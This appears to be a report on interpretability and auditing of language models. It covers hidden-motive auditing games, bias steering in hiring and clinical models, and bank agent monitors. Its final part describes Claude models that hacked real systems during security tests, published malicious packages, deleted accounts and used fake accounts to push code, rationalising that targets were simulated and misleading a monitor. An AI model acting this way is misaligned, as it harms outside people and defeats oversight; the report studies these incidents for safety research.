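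### Finding a planted motive

Testing whether a method can uncover a model's motives requires a model with a known motive that it hides. Researchers at Anthropic made such a model for an auditing game in 2025. They trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal doing so. An auditor wins the game by discovering the motive behind all the odd behaviour.

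In the original game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams of people. Three teams found the motive, but the fourth, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, did not. Later, AI agents won with the help of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that did not include those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search the training data. A bank investigating a purchased model will rarely have that data.

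Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game in 2026 with tools trained only on general text. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs when they had NLAs, which describe activations in sentences. Without NLAs, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as an instance of known reward-model biases.

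This is an advantage over conversation alone, but the agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time and did not find significantly more of the individual biases. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost at once, and NLAs gave no further benefit.

Some features of the set-up may have helped the NLAs. Each NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it may already have contained information about the invented study. The results also depended on the layer used for training. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor would not know in advance which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. Two of the researchers graded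 22 reports by hand to calibrate the new rules, then finalized the rules before grading all the runs.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence that is less favourable to interior tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models further not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

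| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model writes prompts that make the target generate the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best sets of tools used only the target's inputs and outputs. They worked because a second model wrote many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

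Interior tools did help with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% where researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession. They made little difference when the behaviour came from example conversations. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and one kind of steering were the most useful, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit. The study did not include NLAs, so it does not contradict the result from the 2026 game. It does show that an interior tool should have to outperform well-designed prompting, not just ordinary conversation.

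A hidden motive is also easier to define than the reason for one decision. An auditor who discovers that a loan model favours one bank's customers would still need to show that this preference affected the decision to refuse a given applicant.

### When researchers know only the direction

Sometimes researchers cannot know the right answer but can make a particular answer more or less likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to check whether NLAs reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested this suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned it, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The suspicion measured by NLAs rose in all six evaluations tried when the researchers strengthened a direction in the activations that represents being tested, and fell when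 they weakened it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never increased the measured suspicion in eleven evaluations, although several of the decreases could have been noise.

These results support comparisons between groups of transcripts better than claims about a single transcript. The team sampled only 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if any token's description suggested it. In a test about blackmail, this procedure often missed suspicion that the model had openly written down.

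### Comparing the two families

None of the tests above compares LIME or SHAP with a circuit or an NLA on the same decisions, so they don't directly show which family of methods is more reliable. Their scores aren't interchangeable either, because Bilodeau and colleagues' near-random results for SHAP and integrated gradients concern predictions about behaviour, while the score of 0.81 on a known circuit concerns mechanism.

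Attribution methods can still be useful inside a model, since MIB's strongest baselines apply integrated gradients to internal connections. Arora and colleagues say the theorem limiting SHAP and integrated gradients does not apply to their method, because it only produces a ranking, which it learns for a goal the user chooses.

In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph showed features for "ends in 91" at the original sum, and these influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. These interior methods gave evidence of an earlier calculation that input attribution could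 not have given, even if it had scored the sum high and the tool's result low. The agreement between the NLA descriptions and the graph is reassuring, but the researchers had no known mechanism to check either against.

A fair comparison would test both families of methods on the same decisions with the same question. Researchers could take the earlier pair of loan models, only one of which needs both warning signs to refuse, and use each method to predict whether paying off the debt would reverse a refusal. But rerunning the application without the debt always gives the right answer, so neither family could be more accurate. Mechanistic methods have the most to offer on questions that reruns cannot settle, such as whether the model has a motive that no one has thought to test for.

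The table compares the families on what a credible account requires, using results from this and earlier sections:

| Requirement | Input attribution | Circuits and attribution graphs | Text readers of activations, such as NLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal support | Usually based on changed inputs; no evidence about internal steps | Strong if interventions on the original model confirm the parts; backups and unnatural states can mislead | Weak without further tests; editing a description changed a planned rhyme about half the time |
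| Coverage | SHAP and integrated gradients account for the whole difference from a baseline, but not for the mechanism | Typically 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour; much less of GPT-2's mistakes | Unknown; descriptions can omit a hint that changed the answer |
| Uniqueness | Scores change with the method and baseline | Very different circuits can perform the same task | Different descriptions can allow equally good reconstruction |
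| True labels | Inputs such as "debt" already have names | Each feature's label needs its own test | The text supported 24% to 64% of claims about it for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the type of claim |
| Cost | Seconds to minutes for LIME on small models | Hours of work for one short prompt with an attribution graph | Training on two copies of a model, then hundreds of tokens for each activation |
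| Access | Outputs for LIME and Kernel SHAP; weights for gradients | Weights and activations | Activations and a reader trained for that model |

### Whether explanations help people

An accurate explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations helped people judge a deliberately bad image classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Highlighting the snow exposed this fault without any analysis of the classifier's circuits.

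Explanations can also make people trust a model too much. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people used an AI system's advice to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their final answers more accurate. A loan officer who sees a convincing reason for a refusal may similarly be less likely to notice that the refusal was a mistake.

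In the auditing tests, the users of interior tools were mostly AI agents, and they had trouble too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence of a hidden behaviour when tested alone but did not help the agent find it. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, failed to separate the useful output from the noise, or saw the right evidence but did not form the right hypothesis from it.

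## Loan, hiring and medical decisions

Researchers have applied mechanistic methods to language models that screen job candidates, read patients' notes and assess financial text. They have found internal states that shift these models' decisions on average, but the studies do not trace any one person's outcome from the application to the answer. Their best evidence about individuals comes from rerunning a model on the same résumé with a different name.

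### Race and gender in hiring

In 2023 two groups reported that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove race and gender bias in simple hiring tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this held in more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

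With little other information in the prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between the interview rates of Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

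Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning mentioned neither in any of the 63 cases. A rejected candidate could use evidence that the decision on their own résumé changed in this way. If the model samples its answers, some of the changes could be due to chance, so an investigator should run both versions of the résumé many times.

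To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. They averaged the activations for two groups, such as inputs with typically Black and typically White names, and used the difference, after rescaling, as a direction u of length 1. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

If one group averages 2 along the race direction and the other averages 4, the edit moves every résumé to the midpoint, 3, including one that measures 3.8. It does this at every layer and token, so the direction no longer distinguishes between candidates.

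The team tested this on four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. The gaps usually fell to below 1 point and always to below 2.5, even though the directions came from artificial examples, not from the résumés. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also helped explain a bias. When the researchers removed other signs of race and added a college affiliation, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The models could have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. Neutralising the race and gender directions, which the team had found using names and explicit descriptions, removed most of the gap. This suggests the models were responding to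 race, unless those directions also carry information about prestige.

These results are averages over many résumés. To explain one rejection, an investigator could apply the edit to that candidate's résumé alone and see whether the model now offered an interview. A changed answer would show that the race or gender direction mattered in this case, but not how the model got from the name to the decision.

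### Race in clinical models

A similar approach has been much less successful in medicine. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two small models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using sparse autoencoder features and hospital discharge summaries.

The features' labels came from ordinary web text and had to be corrected first. One feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements. Another, supposedly about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass" and actually concerned blood flow. An auditor who repeated the original labels to a patient would have given an explanation that made no sense.

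Only 4.3% of the summaries mention the patient's race, but one feature in each model helped predict race. If we pick one Black and one white patient at random, the feature activates more strongly for the Black patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. It responds to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

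Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 short hospital histories and judged whether each patient might become "belligerent". The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a factor.

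Removing the feature also had a large effect when the models invented a typical patient with a given condition. It worked better than an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

| Condition | Black patients at first | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

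The team next had the models read an individual patient's history and either judge the risk of one of these three conditions or decide whether someone in pain should get medication. Whether otherwise identical notes said "African-American" or "white" made a statistically significant difference in all five tests. The largest difference was for fibroids, where the log-odds of "yes" over "no" were 0.51 higher for Black patients. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 50% for a white patient would give it about 62% for a Black patient with the same history.

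Removing every feature that seemed related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, changed the lead of "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. The racial gap fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and did not change in the other three tests. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

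The belligerence experiment shows that a strong enough push on the race feature can change a judgement. It does not show that the feature normally has this effect, and the removal tests suggest it contributes little to realistic decisions. Ahsan and Wallace think race may be spread more widely through the model in these tasks and mixed with medical concepts. Backup parts of the model could also hide the feature's contribution when it is removed.

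It is hard to say why editing worked for hiring but not here. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and changed a direction at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed selected features, mostly at a single layer. Removing the features at five layers did not help.

Evidence about sex is more limited. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) swaps patients' gender to test whether a clinical classifier relies on irrelevant cues. Its method of adjusting the model reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them, and the paper recommends further validation before any clinical use.

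### Experiments at Barclays

Banks have started to experiment with these methods too. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) introduced them to the financial industry in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, and two Barclays analysts, Tatsat and Shater (2025), tried them on several tasks in *Beyond the Black Box*. In an experiment on loans, they wrote a few biased sentences, recorded which features these activated in a language model, and flagged any loan text in which those features made up a large share of the active ones.

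In the five results shown, the share was 36% to 41% for three sentences with biased wording, such as "Loan denied due to high default rates among female entrepreneurs", and 25% and 28% for two neutral ones. Five sentences are too few to estimate how often the system would be wrong. The system also checks the text for prejudice, so it could miss a model that refused a neutral application because the applicant was a woman.

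In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater strengthened a credit-risk feature in Gemma-2B to improve the model's ratings of financial news. The number of "very positive" statements it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953. The gain is useful, but it does not explain why the model gave any one statement its rating.

In a second paper called *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) monitor software agents, which might place a trade or send a client's instructions. They read an agent's activations just before each step and convert them into features. One small classifier then predicts whether the step requires an outside tool, such as a source of market data, and another predicts whether the next action carries a low, medium or high risk.

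On steps not seen in training, the first classifier was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. When GPT-OSS failed to call a tool it needed, the monitor raised a warning about three quarters of the time. The risk classifier scored higher, at 90.3% and 88.5%, but most actions were low-risk. A monitor that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% for GPT-OSS, because 876 of its 987 actions were low-risk. The classifier caught 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and rated 17 of the other 20 as low-risk.

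The features behind these predictions are not obviously reasons. Those that best predicted the need for a tool had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". The leading features for risk in Gemma concerned passwords and logging in. But the researchers had used keywords to sort actions into risk levels and counted authentication as high-risk, so the classifier may have learned their definition of risk.

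Tatsat and Shater also removed the most important features. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features changed the monitor's prediction in four of ten cases. But they removed the features only from the monitor's input, so the test does not show that the agent used them. They acknowledge this and leave experiments on the agent's choices to future work. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, calls the system a "research setup".

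*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a simpler use of internal states, a probe that ranks a model's answers to financial questions by how likely they are to be wrong. The probe is most useful when the model seems confident. A bank that runs the model on its own computers could use the probe to decide which answers a person should check first. The study covers only numerical answers from three models with 8 to 9 billion weights.

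### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of this kind. Rudin recommends models simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules or a points system.

The argument begins with faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches the model. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, we could use it to make the decisions instead. Any explanation that can't replace the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it will be wrong for one loan applicant in ten, and neither the bank nor the applicants will know which ones.

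This objection is serious for explanations that imitate a model, including LIME's formulas and the replacement models behind attribution graphs. It is less damaging to a limited claim about the model itself, such as how much removing one feature reduced the lead of refusal. Such a claim can be exactly true while leaving most of the computation unexplained. But Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much, such as an account that omits a postcode that decided the case.

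Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, because a dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. If so, a bank gains little or no accuracy by choosing an opaque model that it then has to explain.

For data in tables, there is good evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. One of Rudin's examples is a three-rule model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can use more than 100 pieces of information. For a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin and colleagues built a readable model of home-loan risk that was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with. Microsoft researchers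 reported in 2019 that their readable model and XGBoost, a widely used opaque one, both scored about 0.93 at identifying high earners in census data, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

These older results do not prove that a readable model will match the best opaque one on every bank's data. A bank can test this by training both kinds on its own records. If they are equally accurate, Rudin's conclusion is hard to dispute.

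A readable model can still be unfair. The first rule in the three-rule model predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, so it explicitly treats men and women differently. Because the model is readable, a defendant's lawyer can see this without an investigation.

The accuracy premise is weaker for free text. A points system needs columns such as income and debt, whereas a model given a letter must interpret the text before it can weigh anything. Steerling-8B's readable concept layer reduces its performance only slightly, and Madsen and colleagues found that larger versions predicted the labelled concepts more accurately. But Steerling-8B's other layers are opaque, so it would not meet Rudin's standard, and its benchmarks do not measure loan or medical decisions.

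Making only a monitor readable can also reduce accuracy. In the Barclays experiments, classifiers using raw activations were more accurate on the held-out steps than those using labelled features. Tatsat and Shater kept the labelled features because an auditor can inspect them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no consistent gain in accuracy from adding such features to simpler classifiers, and found that irrelevant correlations could be detected about as well without them.

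A bank could often avoid the choice by splitting the task. A language model would copy the income, the debt and any missed payments from the application into a table, and the bank would apply a readable formula to those entries to make the decision. A refused applicant could then check that the entries match the application and that the formula leads to a refusal. For a simple loan application, the table would probably leave out little that matters.

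This would be harder with a résumé or a patient's history, where the relevant facts vary from person to person and may not fit into columns chosen in advance. Race could still influence the decision if it were left out of the table, because other entries can reveal it, as the discharge summaries did.

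## An investigation of real harmful decisions by Claude models

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. To find out why, its investigators read the models' reasoning, questioned them, reran them on edited transcripts and examined their activations. Much of the investigation concerns whether Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic gave different answers in July and September.

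### What the models did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents:

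- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It attacked neighbouring systems, got into one, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
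- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work, and it broke into another organisation's system.

Anthropic has studied the first three in depth.

### How Anthropic's answer changed

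The company's first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on July 30. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that the internet was simulated, and the company concluded that the model believed this. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.)

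The July account already contained a reason for doubt. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model then argued that the internet must be fake, because it did not recognise the issuers of the security certificates and the systems gave the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine.

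The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident with Mythos 5 and was more cautious. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on August 4 that AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

By August 31, Anthropic suspected motivated reasoning but had not settled whether the models had worked out that the internet was real (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On September 9 it withdrew the July claim. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this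 could cause harm.

This does not mean that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real. Biased reasoning can lead to a sincere but false belief. The later evidence has to show whether the stated belief was reasonable, whether the model's actions depended on it, and whether the model really held it.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

To test whether the model's belief that it was in a simulation was reasonable, Anthropic showed the output of each of the model's tool calls, such as a loaded web page, to separate instances of Mythos 5. These instances saw one output at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as a sign of a real system for only three actions (1%). It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address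 whether the system was real for the other 27%.

So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. But the comparison exaggerates the bias, because the separate instances were asked a direct question and did not know that the prompt had ruled out internet access. Knowing this should have made Mythos 5 more sceptical that its access was real. If it was 99% sure at the start that it was in a simulation, and each output was three times as likely to appear with real internet access as in a simulation, it should still have been 97% sure after one output. After five independent outputs, it should have been only 29% sure.

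Real outputs aren't fully independent, since one very elaborate simulation could have produced them all. Even so, a model weighing the evidence fairly should have become less confident in its assumption over such a long run, or at least tried to test it, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

The model's answers to questions changed in the opposite direction. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to upload the package, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

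The figure then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary. The outside world had not changed, so the jump suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on how its history was presented to it.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the investigators described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. It did so in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% of answers to an ordinary question. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and reduced it to 1% or 2%.

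These answers contradict one another, so they cannot all be honest reports of a stable belief. But a model can give inconsistent answers without having a stable belief to hide. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### What changed its words and what changed its actions

The investigators next resampled the model from edited transcripts. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, they added clues that the internet was real, such as details of genuine certificates. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Clues that the internet was fake didn't change how often it did so much either.

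This is strong evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 acted only because no one had made it consider that the internet might be real. It is weaker evidence that its belief about whether the internet was real had no effect. A model can write that a target may be real and still think that it probably isn't. Suppose it will go ahead unless it is at least 90% sure that the target is real. Clues that raise its estimate from 10% to 50% would then change what it writes but not what it does. Such a model would be reckless, but its belief would still affect whether it went ahead.

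The next experiment fits this interpretation. Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The model's own recent activity also had a large effect. The investigators inserted a message from the user stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the transcript ended with this message, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. Without the message it never stopped. The instruction was the same each time, so a fixed belief about the internet can't explain the decline. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the internal research model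 and Opus 4.7.

All these reruns started from a transcript in which the model had already made many decisions, and in the longer reruns another Claude model simulated the tool outputs. The reruns show what made Mythos 5 continue or stop from a given point, but they show less about why it first took that course.

### Two other models with different reasons

The internal research model put much more effort into checking whether the internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens on it. Some of the evidence did point to a simulation, such as replies that came back implausibly fast, and the model wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It had judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while separate instances judged 66% of the same evidence that way. When the investigators reran the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

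In July, Anthropic was encouraged that this model, the most recent of the three, stopped its attack when it identified the company as real. But in reruns from the point where it had stopped, the model de-escalated within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 43% (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But Anthropic notes that the decisions may be closely related, in which case a model that did not stop early might continue indefinitely.

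This model's behavior still depended on evidence that the environment was real. Replacing the real company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate from 5.5% to zero. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real raised the rate to 100%, compared with 14% for a neutral opening. When the instructions offered a way to give up without a penalty, the model abandoned the task in every rerun soon after it lost its target. This suggests that it searched for other targets partly because it had no acceptable way to stop.

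Opus 4.7 never claimed that its target was simulated. Asked whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It assumed that a company reachable from the exercise, with the right name, must be part of the exercise. The investigators therefore tried adding evidence about permission as well as evidence of reality:

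| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice, most of the remaining activity consisted of reading pages or data, not changing anything.

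This causal result is clearer than any for Mythos 5, because one kind of evidence changed the model's actions and the other did not. It also shows why investigators cannot assume that the explanation for one incident applies to another. All three models attacked real systems during similar exercises, but telling Opus 4.7 that its target was real would not have stopped it.

### What the activations add

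Reruns and questions cannot show whether Mythos 5 represented the internet as real while it was writing that it was simulated, so the investigators examined its activations with two tools. One, the template lens (T-lens), measures how closely the model's current activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text. The score for "perhaps", for example, can be high even if the model writes something else.

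In sentences that described the environment as simulated, Anthropic found raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. No such words appeared in the text. The difference is small, and the control suggests that about 70% of the raised scores would have occurred anyway. A raised score indicates a resemblance to text that precedes such words, which is not necessarily doubt about whether the internet is real.

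The other tool was natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences and often confabulate. For 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not raise the question. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page for the payment company Stripe, but the NLA description referred to "a real Stripe Checkout page".

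This has several possible explanations that don't involve a hidden belief. A "real" checkout page might just mean one that loaded properly. The NLA might also itself have inferred that the page was real from information about it in the activation. This is especially concerning because NLAs usually start as copies of the model under study, and separate instances of Mythos 5 judged most of the tool outputs to be real. The assessment does not report how often NLAs describe things as real when a model is actually in a simulation. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether 19% is high.

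NLAs also seemed to detect rationalisation when Mythos 5 answered questions. In 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". To reduce the risk of a chance result, the investigators counted an answer only if such descriptions appeared for at least ten tokens in at least three of five NLA samples. But they note that the NLA may only have described the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued the task afterwards.

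A comparison with the internal research model does not rule out the harmless reading. The investigators found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers in which that model continued, and no reliable signal in those where it acknowledged that the target was real and stopped. We would expect this difference under the harmless reading too, since an answer in which the model agrees to stop contains no argument for continuing. A better control would be answers in which a model argues correctly, on good evidence, that its environment is simulated.

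Anthropic says the evidence from the model's internals is inconclusive by itself but weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The company puts the most trust in the chain of thought and the answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable given how new NLAs are, but experience with a source does not make the source accurate. The chain of thought had misled the company in July, and it also misled one of the company's monitoring systems. On the Mythos 5 transcript, that monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning.

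### The UK AISI investigation

The UK AISI incident provides a second set of evidence about Mythos 5. UK AISI's researchers had deliberately allowed internet access, their standard practice at the time. They ran one challenge 122 times with several models and counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 came from 9 of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

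The institute published its findings on October 23. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that the model would have read just before submitting the code and added evidence that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the developer.

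After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Anthropic similarly found that evidence that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. The institute's result is more worrying, because explicit statements that the developer was real did not stop the attack, while in Anthropic's experiment one explicit line did. Differences in set-up could explain this. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output and replayed a few turns, while the institute put its additions in a summary and let the model work for up to 50 turns. If instructions lose their effect as the model continues, as the experiment with scope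 reminders suggests, the longer run gave the model more opportunity to disregard them.

Järviniemi and colleagues also made biased reasoning easier to check for by listing 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counting how often each model used them when asked whether the developer was real. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the developer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human developers who use AI assistants have such files too. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model tested. In every model, all the invalid justifications found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

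The researchers think a drive to complete assigned tasks probably caused the bias, but call their evidence relatively indirect. They relied heavily on the models' reasoning and answers, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. They did not examine activations, so their work neither supports nor weakens the NLA and T-lens results.

They then tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on why newer Claude models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may more often have recognised that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs,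 and the newer Claude models much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Interior methods might help. Researchers could suppress the representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the attacks return.

### How far the explanation goes

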